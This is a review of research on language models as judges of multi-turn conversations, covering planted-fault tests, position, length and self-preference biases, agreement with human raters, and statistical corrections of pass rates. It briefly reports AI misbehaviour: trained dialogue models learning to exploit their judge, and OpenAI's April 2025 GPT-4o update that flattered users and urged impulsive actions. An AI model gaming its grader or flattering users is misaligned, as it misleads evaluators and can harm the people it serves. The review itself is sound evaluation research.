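In one conversation about a machine-learning paper, the user asks whether the "little indicator things" in the training method are learned. The assistant replies that it can't tell from the material whether they are, although the paper says that training doesn't adjust them. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, picked the right conversation and the right round but labelled the fault evasion instead of unnecessary refusal. Tang and colleagues describe this as the main kind of failure that the three-part test exposes, but don't report how often it happens overall.

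They do give all 21 verdicts for one pair about an annual report by Monsanto, an agricultural company. Of the 17 judges that picked the better conversation, four (about a quarter) named the wrong round, though one pair can't establish a general rate. GPT-5.5 picked the wrong winner, yet the round and fault type it named both matched the answer key. The match was a coincidence, because each judge had to name the worst round in the conversation it rejected, and GPT-5.5 had rejected the better one.

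A wrong diagnosis matters little if a developer only wants to know which of two assistants is better. It matters more if the developer wants to fix the fault, or if the aggregation rule takes the lowest turn score, because that rule depends on finding the right reply. Dropping the fault type from the test barely changed the ranking of the judges (a correlation of 0.968), but judges still had to name the right round.

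### Changing the prompt, the author or the format

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse as a judge than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts. These added hints about easily confused faults, a comparison of the most likely fault types, decision rules, and a list of diagnostic questions to answer first. None of them brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy that Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 reached with the standard prompt. The researchers conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability, and they suspect that Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of reasoning too low.

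In another of their experiments, however, Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 then rose from 11th to 3rd place as a judge, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times. This experiment had only 107 usable pairs, but it suggests that Opus 4.7's low rank partly reflects which model wrote the conversations.

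Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preference, but a more likely explanation is that a model recognizes the faults it planted more easily because it interprets the seven definitions the same way when planting faults and when judging. The same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so favoring its own writing couldn't help a judge choose between them.

The judges also graded 100 of the pairs pointwise, from 1 to 10. The instructions reserved 10 for a conversation with no faults and set 4 to 6 for one with a single clear, moderate fault. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than those with a single bad reply. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point despite these instructions.

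### Where the fault occurs

RankJudge's published results aren't split by round, so they don't show whether judges miss early or late faults more often. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested this with 100 safe spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o produced 24,000 versions by rewriting one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. The judges, mostly small models that can process audio, scored the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1.

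Ivry and Watanabe measured the drop in average score at the severity level where it was smallest. For Llama-3.1-8B, which read transcripts, this drop was 0.457, but drops differed by an average of 0.310 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. For Qwen2-Audio, also using transcripts, the smallest drop was only 0.229, and the average difference by position was 0.029. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a judge that reacts weakly to every fault can't react very differently to early and late ones. The exact figures are uncertain, since Qwen2-Audio's drop is near zero in another table in the paper.

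Human raters recognized 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. People could therefore notice the planted turns wherever they occurred.

This comparison covers only the first and last turns. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites research finding that language models generally make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long input. Judges may therefore miss faults in the middle of a 50-turn transcript, but neither RankJudge nor the spoken dialogues show whether they do. A developer can check a particular judge by planting the same fault at several positions in real transcripts.

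Length can also affect a score when there is no fault. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a collection of dialogues for finding images, a judge tended to rate longer dialogues as more natural. Unfiltered dialogues scored higher for naturalness than filtered ones, but there was no significant difference between the two groups when the dialogues had the same number of turns. Comparing whole-transcript scores without matching for length can therefore favor the model whose conversations are longer.

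### Earlier verdicts in the same chat

Some evaluators save money by having the judge grade many items in a single chat, where its earlier verdicts remain in the input. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use. Each model answered either in a new chat or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had the same answer.

The earlier verdicts changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large when the model was already uncertain about an item, and five earlier verdicts had as much influence as 50. Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the most common earlier answer, but the average bias score is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from that answer. The direction of the effect is therefore less clear than its size. About 7% of the answers were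 unreadable, and under the least favorable assumption about them, the effect nearly disappears.

Temkit recommends a new chat for each item, which helps whatever the direction of the effect. Even with separate calls, as in MT-Bench, a bad first reply could affect the grade for the second. To measure this, an evaluator could keep the second reply fixed and vary only the quality of the first.

### Swapping the order

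In a swap test, the judge compares the same two replies twice, in opposite orders. Suppose it picks reply A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The average is 60%. More generally, if being first adds d to a reply's chance of winning and being second subtracts d, the average of the two orders is the chance without any order effect:

((q + d) + (q − d)) / 2 = q

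Some evaluators instead count a win only if both runs agree, as Zheng and colleagues did. In the example, A then wins 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time, B wins 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the remaining 56% are ties. This avoids awarding a win because of position, but it discards many comparisons when the order effect is strong. Tang and colleagues randomized the order in each RankJudge pair, which balances the effect over many pairs but not within one.

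Swapping the order of two answers often changes the judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. The judges picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

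Not all of these changes come from the order. If a judge with no order preference gives its usual verdict 86% of the time, two gradings will disagree in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of cases. An evaluator can separate order effects from random variation by also repeating the comparison in the same order, or by checking whether the changes favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent results. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one, which random variation can't explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such results and a much weaker preference, choosing the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38.

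The preferred position depends on the judge. Most of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in replies, favored the second version, but Llama-4-Maverick favored the first and GPT-5.4 had no clear preference. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 4.74% bias towards the first position when judging multi-turn spoken dialogues.

When ties are allowed, a judge's verdict can change with the order without reversing. Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge picks the same winner in both orders 55 times, declares a tie in both orders 15 times, declares a tie in only one order 18 times and reverses its choice 12 times. Its reversal rate is 12%, but its verdict depends on the order in 30% of the pairs (18 + 12). A study that reports one of these rates isn't comparable with a study that reports the other.

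Averaging the judge's verdicts across both orders doesn't correct a mistake that it makes in both. For example, a judge that always picks the longer reply will pick it in either position.

### Length and style

Model judges in *MTalk-Bench* favored longer replies by 17.3%, while people judging the same kind of dialogues favored them by 12.9%. Longer replies often contain more useful information, so the human preference is a rough estimate of how much of the model judges' preference is justified. That leaves 4.4 points as possible bias. A stricter test would lengthen a reply without adding information.

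RankJudge has a more controlled example for style. In one pair, two replies make the same three corrections to a user's false claims. The good reply starts with the main correction, while the disorganized one starts with a technical detail and puts the main correction in the middle. Such pairs were among the hardest to judge, so judges often fail to penalize poor structure when all the facts are right. They were also the hardest to write. GPT-5.5 rejected 130 of the 174 candidates at the second check, usually because the supposedly disorganized reply was clear enough.

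### Three judges on the same long conversations

The choice of judge can affect scores even when the judges nearly always agree. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A model that suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats, makes the same kind of mistake as the assistant that proposed a walnut cake.

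A program grades one of the six task categories. In the other five, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each check the final reply against one criterion at a time. Across 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.835. Ye and colleagues fixed the criteria in advance and filtered out ambiguous tasks, so agreement would probably be lower on ordinary conversations.

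The final scores still differed by up to 8.7 points:

| Model graded | GPT-5.2 as judge | Qwen 3.6 as judge | DeepSeek-V4 Pro as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.7 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| Average of all 22 | 59.0 | 63.8 | 60.1 |

These totals include the category that a program grades, where the judges can't differ. Without that category, the 8.7-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 10.

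The scoring rule helps to explain why judges that agree so often give such different scores. In three categories, a response that fails one essential criterion, such as avoiding plants toxic to cats, scores zero on the whole task. A single disagreement about such a criterion can therefore change the task's score by up to 100 points. The judges' average scores differed by 7.2 to 9.6 points in these categories, compared with 2.7 and 6.5 in the two without such a rule. Ye and colleagues instead point out that the categories with the largest gaps require more open-ended judgments, and both explanations may be correct.

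The rankings hardly changed between judges, with correlations of at least 0.98, and GPT-5.5 always came first. But across 22 models with widely spread scores, the correlation can be high even when models with close scores change places. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh when GPT-5.2 was the judge and tied for third when Qwen 3.6 was.

### Whether judges favor their own models

Ye and colleagues found that judges did not score models from their own family significantly higher. The difference was 0.4 points (p = 0.24) after adjusting for the judges' strictness and the models' ability. With only three judges and a few models from each family, the test could have missed a small preference.

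Other studies do find a bias toward the judge's own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen did so, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges evidently favor the content or style of their own answers.

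A judge may prefer its own answer for good reason, so it is important to compare its scores with those of outside judges. Suppose it gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 7. If outside judges give the same scores, there is no sign of bias, but if they give both answers 7, the extra point may be self-preference. Raw scores alone can mislead. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points higher than others' and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other differences.

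*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B.

The main difference in design is how much freedom the judge has. A judge ranking whole medical answers decides which qualities matter most, and may prefer the ones its own answers tend to have. In Hy-MultiTurn, the judge decides whether a reply meets one specific criterion, with a note on what counts, which leaves it much less discretion. Yes-or-no criteria don't fully prevent bias, however. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading too.

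### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults make a judge's task easier in one respect, because the RankJudge instructions for comparing pairs state that the worse conversation has exactly one faulty reply and list the seven possible faults. A judge of ordinary conversations doesn't know whether there is a fault, and it can report faults in good conversations. Natural faults may also be subtler than faults written to fit a definition, or several may occur together.

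A list of planted faults can also omit common problems. Ye and colleagues based their six categories on failures in a real Chinese chatbot, then had a language model label 1,875 other conversations from a pool of likely problem cases. Of the 1,354 with a substantial problem, only 47.5% fitted one of the categories. Most of the others had problems such as unsupported claims and failed tool calls.

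*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied faults that nobody had planted, in an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand. A program generated the customers' messages, and people reviewed the transcripts and the assistant's actions. In one scenario, the customer says, "I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway." Judging the reply requires knowing what is already in the cart. Zhang and colleagues rated the judge as moderately good at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and poor at catching faults that depend on several turns. These ratings are descriptions, not measured detection rates.

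The judge could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalizing the reply. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and in 113 of those cases it lowered the score for matching the brand's tone. A planted-fault test that counts only scores would record a wrong diagnosis, even though the judge's notes described the problem.

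## Comparisons with human raters

Researchers can check whether a judge detects a fault they planted, but most of what people value in a conversation has no known answer to check against. For these qualities, they have people assess the same conversations and measure how closely the judge's scores match the human assessments. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than chance.

### The 80% figure from 2023

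In the best-known result, from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts over 80% of the time. The 58 experts, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of replies to at least 20 of the two-turn questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The replies came from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

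Agreement here is the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen comparison. The 80% figure covers only comparisons in which both picked a winner. GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the replies swapped places.

| Who agrees with whom | Turn 1, ties included | Turn 1, ties excluded | Turn 2, ties included | Turn 2, ties excluded |
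| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (comparing pairs) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (rating replies separately) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removed over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably the hardest ones. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person gave the same verdict about two-thirds of the time.

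GPT-4 agreed with people as often on the second turn, where it saw both complete conversations, as on the first. But each vote still concerned a single reply, so the figures don't measure agreement about whole conversations.

The 80% agreement also depends on which models were tested. With ties excluded, agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those with very different win rates. Developers today usually compare models that are close in quality, so the lower end of this range is more relevant to them.

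When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a mistake, while others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Newer judges on the same votes

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons. With ties excluded, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, no better than GPT-4 in 2023. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

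Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of the difference, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. The rest is probably because the percentage excludes ties and the kappa includes them. They instead attribute the difference to MT-Bench's balanced mix of verdicts, but for a given number of possible verdicts, a balanced mix makes chance agreement as low as possible.

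A kappa near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that these judges are poor, because human raters also disagree about MT-Bench conversations. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, described earlier, the human raters had an alpha of only 0.48. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which of two answers is objectively correct, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Developers therefore can't rely on a judge's results on one kind of task when choosing a judge for another.

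The study also found two judges that were consistent but biased by the order of the replies. Norman and colleagues measured test–retest reliability by repeating gradings at temperature 0. They separately measured bias by showing the judge each pair of replies in both orders and calculating how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95.

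Agreement with human raters didn't reveal Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias either. Its kappa on MT-Bench was 0.437, close to the 0.447 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost no position bias. Developers therefore need to measure repeatability, order effects and human agreement separately.

### The limit set by human disagreement

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose each comparison has one correct verdict out of two, and each person independently finds it with probability a. Two people then agree with probability

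h = a² + (1 − a)²

If two people agree 81% of the time, as on the first turn of MT-Bench (h = 0.81), then each finds the correct verdict about 89% of the time (a ≈ 0.89). A perfect judge would agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did at 85%. Under these assumptions, that figure would mean that GPT-4 found the correct verdict about 94% of the time.

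The assumptions favor the judge. If GPT-4 and people share a weakness, such as a bias toward longer replies, they will agree on some wrong verdicts. Other comparisons may have no correct verdict, because one person wants a short answer and another wants detail. In those cases, the best a judge can do is predict what most people would choose.

Errors in human ratings limit how strongly a judge's numerical ratings can correlate with them. If two people's ratings correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge's ratings can correlate with one person's at no more than √r. This limit is 0.71 when r = 0.5, and averaging five people's ratings raises it to 0.91. A judge's correlation with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many raters there were and how closely they agreed.

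### Narrow and broad questions

Recent studies of conversations asked judges and people to decide very different things. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on spoken conversations of three to eight turns. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model makes the right kind of conversational move, such as repeating itself when asked. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) covers assistants that look things up with software tools. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues) studied social dialogue among several participants.

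| Study | What the judge assessed | Kappa with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moore and colleagues | Whether the last reply is an acceptable kind of move | 0.90 |
| Gosai and colleagues | Whether the last reply meets one specific criterion | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the assistant resolved a request | 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | 0.53 |
| Samanta and colleagues | Multi-party social dialogue | 0.11 to 0.17 |

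The *Audio MultiChallenge* figures come from 1,712 human decisions, the largest human sample whose size is known. The benchmark is based on MultiChallenge, a text benchmark that grades each conversation with one yes-or-no question written for it. Gosai and colleagues split that question into several smaller ones to make the judge more reliable. In one kind of task, which resembles the dinner conversations, the user mentions a nut allergy early on and later asks for a dessert recipe. Human contributors wrote the criteria after a model had failed in a way they could verify. People then graded replies from two models, and six model judges graded the same replies as text. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the people most (0.873) and DeepSeek V3.1 least (0.765).

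Agreement on whole tasks can be lower than agreement on single criteria, because a reply passes only if it meets all its criteria, of which there are 3.8 on average. If the judge agrees with a person on 93% of criteria and its disagreements are independent, it matches the person on every criterion in about 0.93^3.8 = 76% of tasks. The overall verdicts would match more often, because a disagreement on one criterion doesn't change the verdict when the reply also fails another.

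The NC-Bench result is higher but much less certain because it comes from 60 replies and one human annotator. In one example, the user says "Got it" after an explanation, and an acceptable response is "Glad to help clarify!" rather than the same explanation again. The judge, Mistral Large, assigns each reply a label such as "repeat" or "paraphrase", and fixed rules turn the labels into a pass or a fail.

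Mistral Large and the annotator chose the same label for 47 of the 60 replies, a kappa of 0.749. They agreed on pass or fail for 57, because in 10 of the 13 label disagreements, both labels led to the same result. The 95% interval for the pass-or-fail agreement rate runs from about 86% to 99%.

The choice of replies also raised this kappa, because Moore and colleagues deliberately sampled more replies from the patterns that models often fail. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so passes and failures must have been about equally common. The best models pass about 91% of the time on the benchmark's basic set. If 90% of the sampled replies had passed, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.72.

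### Judging the quality of a dialogue

*ToolTurns* has a judge decide whether the assistant fully resolved each of the user's three requests, and rate the same dialogues on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for resolved requests and 0.53 for the quality ratings. The kappa for the quality ratings includes partial credit for near misses, which usually raises kappa, so the real gap may be larger than it looks. The paper's account of this check doesn't give the number of dialogues or raters, so neither figure has a margin of error.

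The two assessments also favor different models, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first of nine models on quality and second to last on resolved requests. In one dialogue, the user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three of the user's requests but scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality because it never contradicted the database. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. The judge found that it resolved all three requests, but it scored 0.60 for quality.

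A judge and a person can also agree on a wrong verdict because they follow the same instructions. In another dialogue, the user asked for the Pacific time of a meeting at 11:00 Central Time on September 30. The conversion tool ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 9:00, but the judge, instructed to check answers against the tool's results, failed the reply. A human rater with those instructions would probably fail it too, and kappa would count the mistake as agreement.

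The same limit applies to narrow criteria. The high kappas in *Audio MultiChallenge* show that judges apply the criteria much as people do, but they don't show that the criteria cover everything that matters. The share of criteria a model met also rose almost linearly with the length of its replies. Gosai and colleagues reviewed replies by the Gemini models and concluded that their high scores came from better understanding rather than length.

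### Judging social conversation

The judges did worst on social dialogue with several participants. Samanta and colleagues tested judges that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, so old or weak models don't explain the result. In controlled tests, the judges detected extreme topic changes but preferred messages in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the judges were classifying style instead of following the conversation.

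A side experiment in *ToolTurns* suggests the same. GPT-4o-mini rated how realistic the user was in each dialogue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated users averaged about 0.77, while users with human-written lines averaged 0.61, even excluding one-line dialogues. However, the simulated dialogues were longer and had a different assistant, and the human-written lines came from a benchmark, where the wording can be unnaturally brief.

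Weak agreement with human raters can matter when developers train a model on a judge's scores. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared judges with human annotations of 50 samples of everyday dialogue. After extensive work on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge, and its scores correlated with the annotations at 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.56. The researchers then used a much smaller and cheaper judge for training, partly because its scores were in line with those of Opus 4.5, which is weak support because Opus 4.5 itself matched people only modestly. The paper also shows examples of trained models that had learned to exploit the judge.

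### Whole conversations between people, and between people and AI

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (September 2026), Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues tested four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on much longer conversations. The first set contained 1,636 recorded conversations between pairs of strangers, each lasting at least 25 minutes. Afterwards the participants answered survey questions, such as how much they had enjoyed the conversation, and the researchers combined the answers into a success score.

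The highest correlation between a judge's ratings and this score was 0.32. When one of the 91 most successful conversations was paired with one of the 35 least successful, the best ratings ranked the more successful one higher about 94% of the time. Always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. In 1,000 pairs with smaller differences, the best judge was right 66% of the time and the length rule 61%. These results use each judge's best prompt, so a new prompt might do slightly worse.

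The second set contained 200 calls about flight bookings. For each of 40 tasks, a caller spoke to four AI voice systems and one human agent. About four raters per task compared the calls in pairs, casting 1,606 votes on 397 pairs. The table shows how often each method matched the majority vote when there was one. The human figure comes from comparing each rater with the others.

| Question | Human rater | Choosing the shorter call | Best judge |
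| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent handled the task better? | 84.2% | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Which agent sounded more human? | 86.7% | 60.4% | 67.2% |

People agreed with each other far more often than the judges agreed with them, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' poor results here. But the study didn't include the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show how well the best current judges would do.

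The two length rules are opposites. A long chat between strangers suggests that they enjoyed it, whereas a long call to change a flight suggests that something went wrong. A judge that always preferred longer conversations would look fairly accurate on the first set and do worse than chance on the second.

### Why agreement varies so much

Agreement varies partly because some questions are more specific than others. Within *ToolTurns*, the same judge agreed with people more on whether a request was resolved than on quality, and within NC-Bench, more on pass or fail than on detailed labels. A specific criterion leaves less for each rater to interpret. A judge with one criterion, as in HealthBench, also doesn't have to weigh an error against a friendly tone.

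Difficulty affects accuracy separately from the instructions. In Züfle and colleagues' study, the judges had the same instructions for both groups of conversations between strangers, but their accuracy fell from over 90% to below 70% when the differences were smaller.

Human disagreement explains most of the shortfall in agreement between judges and people on MT-Bench, where they agree about as often as two people do, but little of the shortfall on the flight calls. For social dialogue, evidence that the judges favor an assistant-like style suggests that their grading is flawed, although people may well disagree more about a group chat than about a booking.

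The kappas in the table above can't separate these causes, because the studies differ in their judges, conversations, raters and proportions of good replies. A better experiment would have several people assess the same conversations twice, once with a broad quality rating and once with specific criteria, and then compare each judge with those people on both kinds of assessment.

### Correcting the judge's scale

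Some disagreement arises only because the judge uses the scale differently from people. A judge might rank conversations exactly as people do but score each one two points higher. The essay graders described earlier show how large such differences can be.

*MELISSA*, a grading method presented at a workshop on multi-turn interactions, divides a long conversation into parts and learns corrections from human scores. It was tested on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system and scored by experts. Correcting the judge's bias reduced its error by over 50%, and a corrected GPT-4o-mini did better than an uncorrected Claude 3.5. Adding a step in which a model audited the scores had mixed results and often made good scores worse.

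The paper concludes that judges have trouble with the scale, not with telling good conversations from bad ones. The reduction in error alone doesn't prove that. Suppose experts give four interviews 4, 5, 6 and 5, and a judge gives all of them 8. The average error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 from every score cuts it to 0.5 points, a reduction of 83%, but the judge still scores all four interviews the same. A study of such corrections should also report how well the judge ranks the conversations.

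Züfle and colleagues propose a simple correction that anyone can apply to a new judge. The judge first scores a fixed set of 32 conversations with known human scores. The corrected score for any other conversation is then

corrected score = m_human + (s_human / s_judge) × (judge's score − m_judge)

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation on the 32 conversations. For example, suppose the human scores have a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and the judge's have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A judge's score of 7.5 then becomes 7.8 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 8.7.

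The correction also brought the judges' scores closer together on the flight calls, which were not used to calculate it. The average distance between two judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29 for overall success. But the correction never changes the order in which a judge ranks the conversations, so it cannot improve a bad ranking.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge gives only passes and fails, a developer can estimate how many conversations people would have passed. This requires human verdicts on a sample and two measurements from it. Sensitivity is the share of human-passed conversations that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human-failed conversations that the judge also fails. The judge's observed pass rate combines correct passes and wrong ones:

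observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. In 1,000 conversations, about 769 are good. The judge passes 731 of those and 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

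The correction adjusts the total but doesn't change individual verdicts. In this example, about 9% of the passes and 19% of the fails are still wrong, and the formula doesn't identify which ones.

### The margin of error

A corrected rate is less certain than the judge's own rate, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Let p be the observed rate in n conversations and t the corrected rate. Let a be the sensitivity, measured on g good conversations, and b the specificity, measured on h bad ones. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is approximately

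SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + t² × a(1 − a)/g + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/h] / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge graded 2,000 conversations and people labeled a random sample of 200 others, rating 154 good and 46 bad. The judge's pass rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 percentage points, while the corrected rate of 77% has a margin of ±6.8 points. If the judge graded 20,000 conversations instead, the corrected rate's margin would only fall to ±6.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, especially the 46 bad conversations.

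The formula isn't the best use of the labels in this case. The share of the 200 random conversations that people passed already estimates the true rate, with a margin of ±5.8 points. A better method takes the judge's pass rate on all the conversations and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate in the labeled sample. If people passed 77% of the sample and the judge passed 80% of both the sample and the full set, the estimate is 80 − 3 = 77%. This matches the estimate from the human labels alone, but the margin is smaller, at about ±4.9 points.

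The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the labeled sample isn't random. For example, a developer might label extra failures to measure specificity more precisely. The human pass rate in that sample would not be a good estimate of the overall pass rate, but the sensitivity and specificity could still be right.

When each conversation contributes several graded turns, the formula underestimates the standard error. The developer can instead resample whole conversations, as Schessl did, from both the labeled and the unlabeled set, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected rates. Readers can check the correction if the developer also reports the uncorrected rate, the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of human labels behind each one.

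### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable if the judge can barely distinguish good conversations from bad ones. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.45, the denominator is only 0.05, so a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad conversations equally often, and its pass rate contains no information about the true rate.

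The correction can also give an impossible result. If the specificity is 0.70, the judge should pass at least 30% of conversations even if all of them are bad. An observed pass rate of 25% would give a corrected rate of about −8%. A negative rate can occur by chance in a small sample, or because the judge behaves differently on the new conversations.

Such a difference is most serious when a developer compares two assistants. Suppose the judge passes 80% of each assistant's conversations, but its specificity is 0.70 for the first and 0.50 for the second, whose mistakes sound more convincing. The corrected rates are 77% and 67%. A developer who measured specificity only on the first assistant would report a tie. The human-labeled sample therefore has to include conversations from every assistant in the comparison, and the developer needs new labels after changing the judge, its prompt or the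 kind of conversation.

Errors in the human labels also affect the correction. If one rater labels each conversation and sometimes makes mistakes, some of the judge's correct verdicts count as errors, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are usually too low. Having several people label the same conversations and discuss their disagreements reduces this problem. If they still disagree, the "true" pass rate depends on whose labels are used.

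The labels also have to match the result the developer reports. If one failed reply fails the whole conversation, the developer needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for whole conversations. As calculated earlier, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of good replies can wrongly fail 40% of good ten-turn conversations, so using its reply-level figures in the formula would give the wrong correction.

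## Records from evaluations used in release decisions

Developers use model-graded conversations when deciding whether to release an assistant, whereas in most of the studies above the scores did not inform any decision. After release, developers also see how the assistant behaves with real users. Outsiders learn about these evaluations mainly from the developers' own documents, and each developer chooses what to disclose about its own product.

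### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

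OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on stored test sets, generally looked good, especially those that tested behavior. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, which the release process did not test for. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

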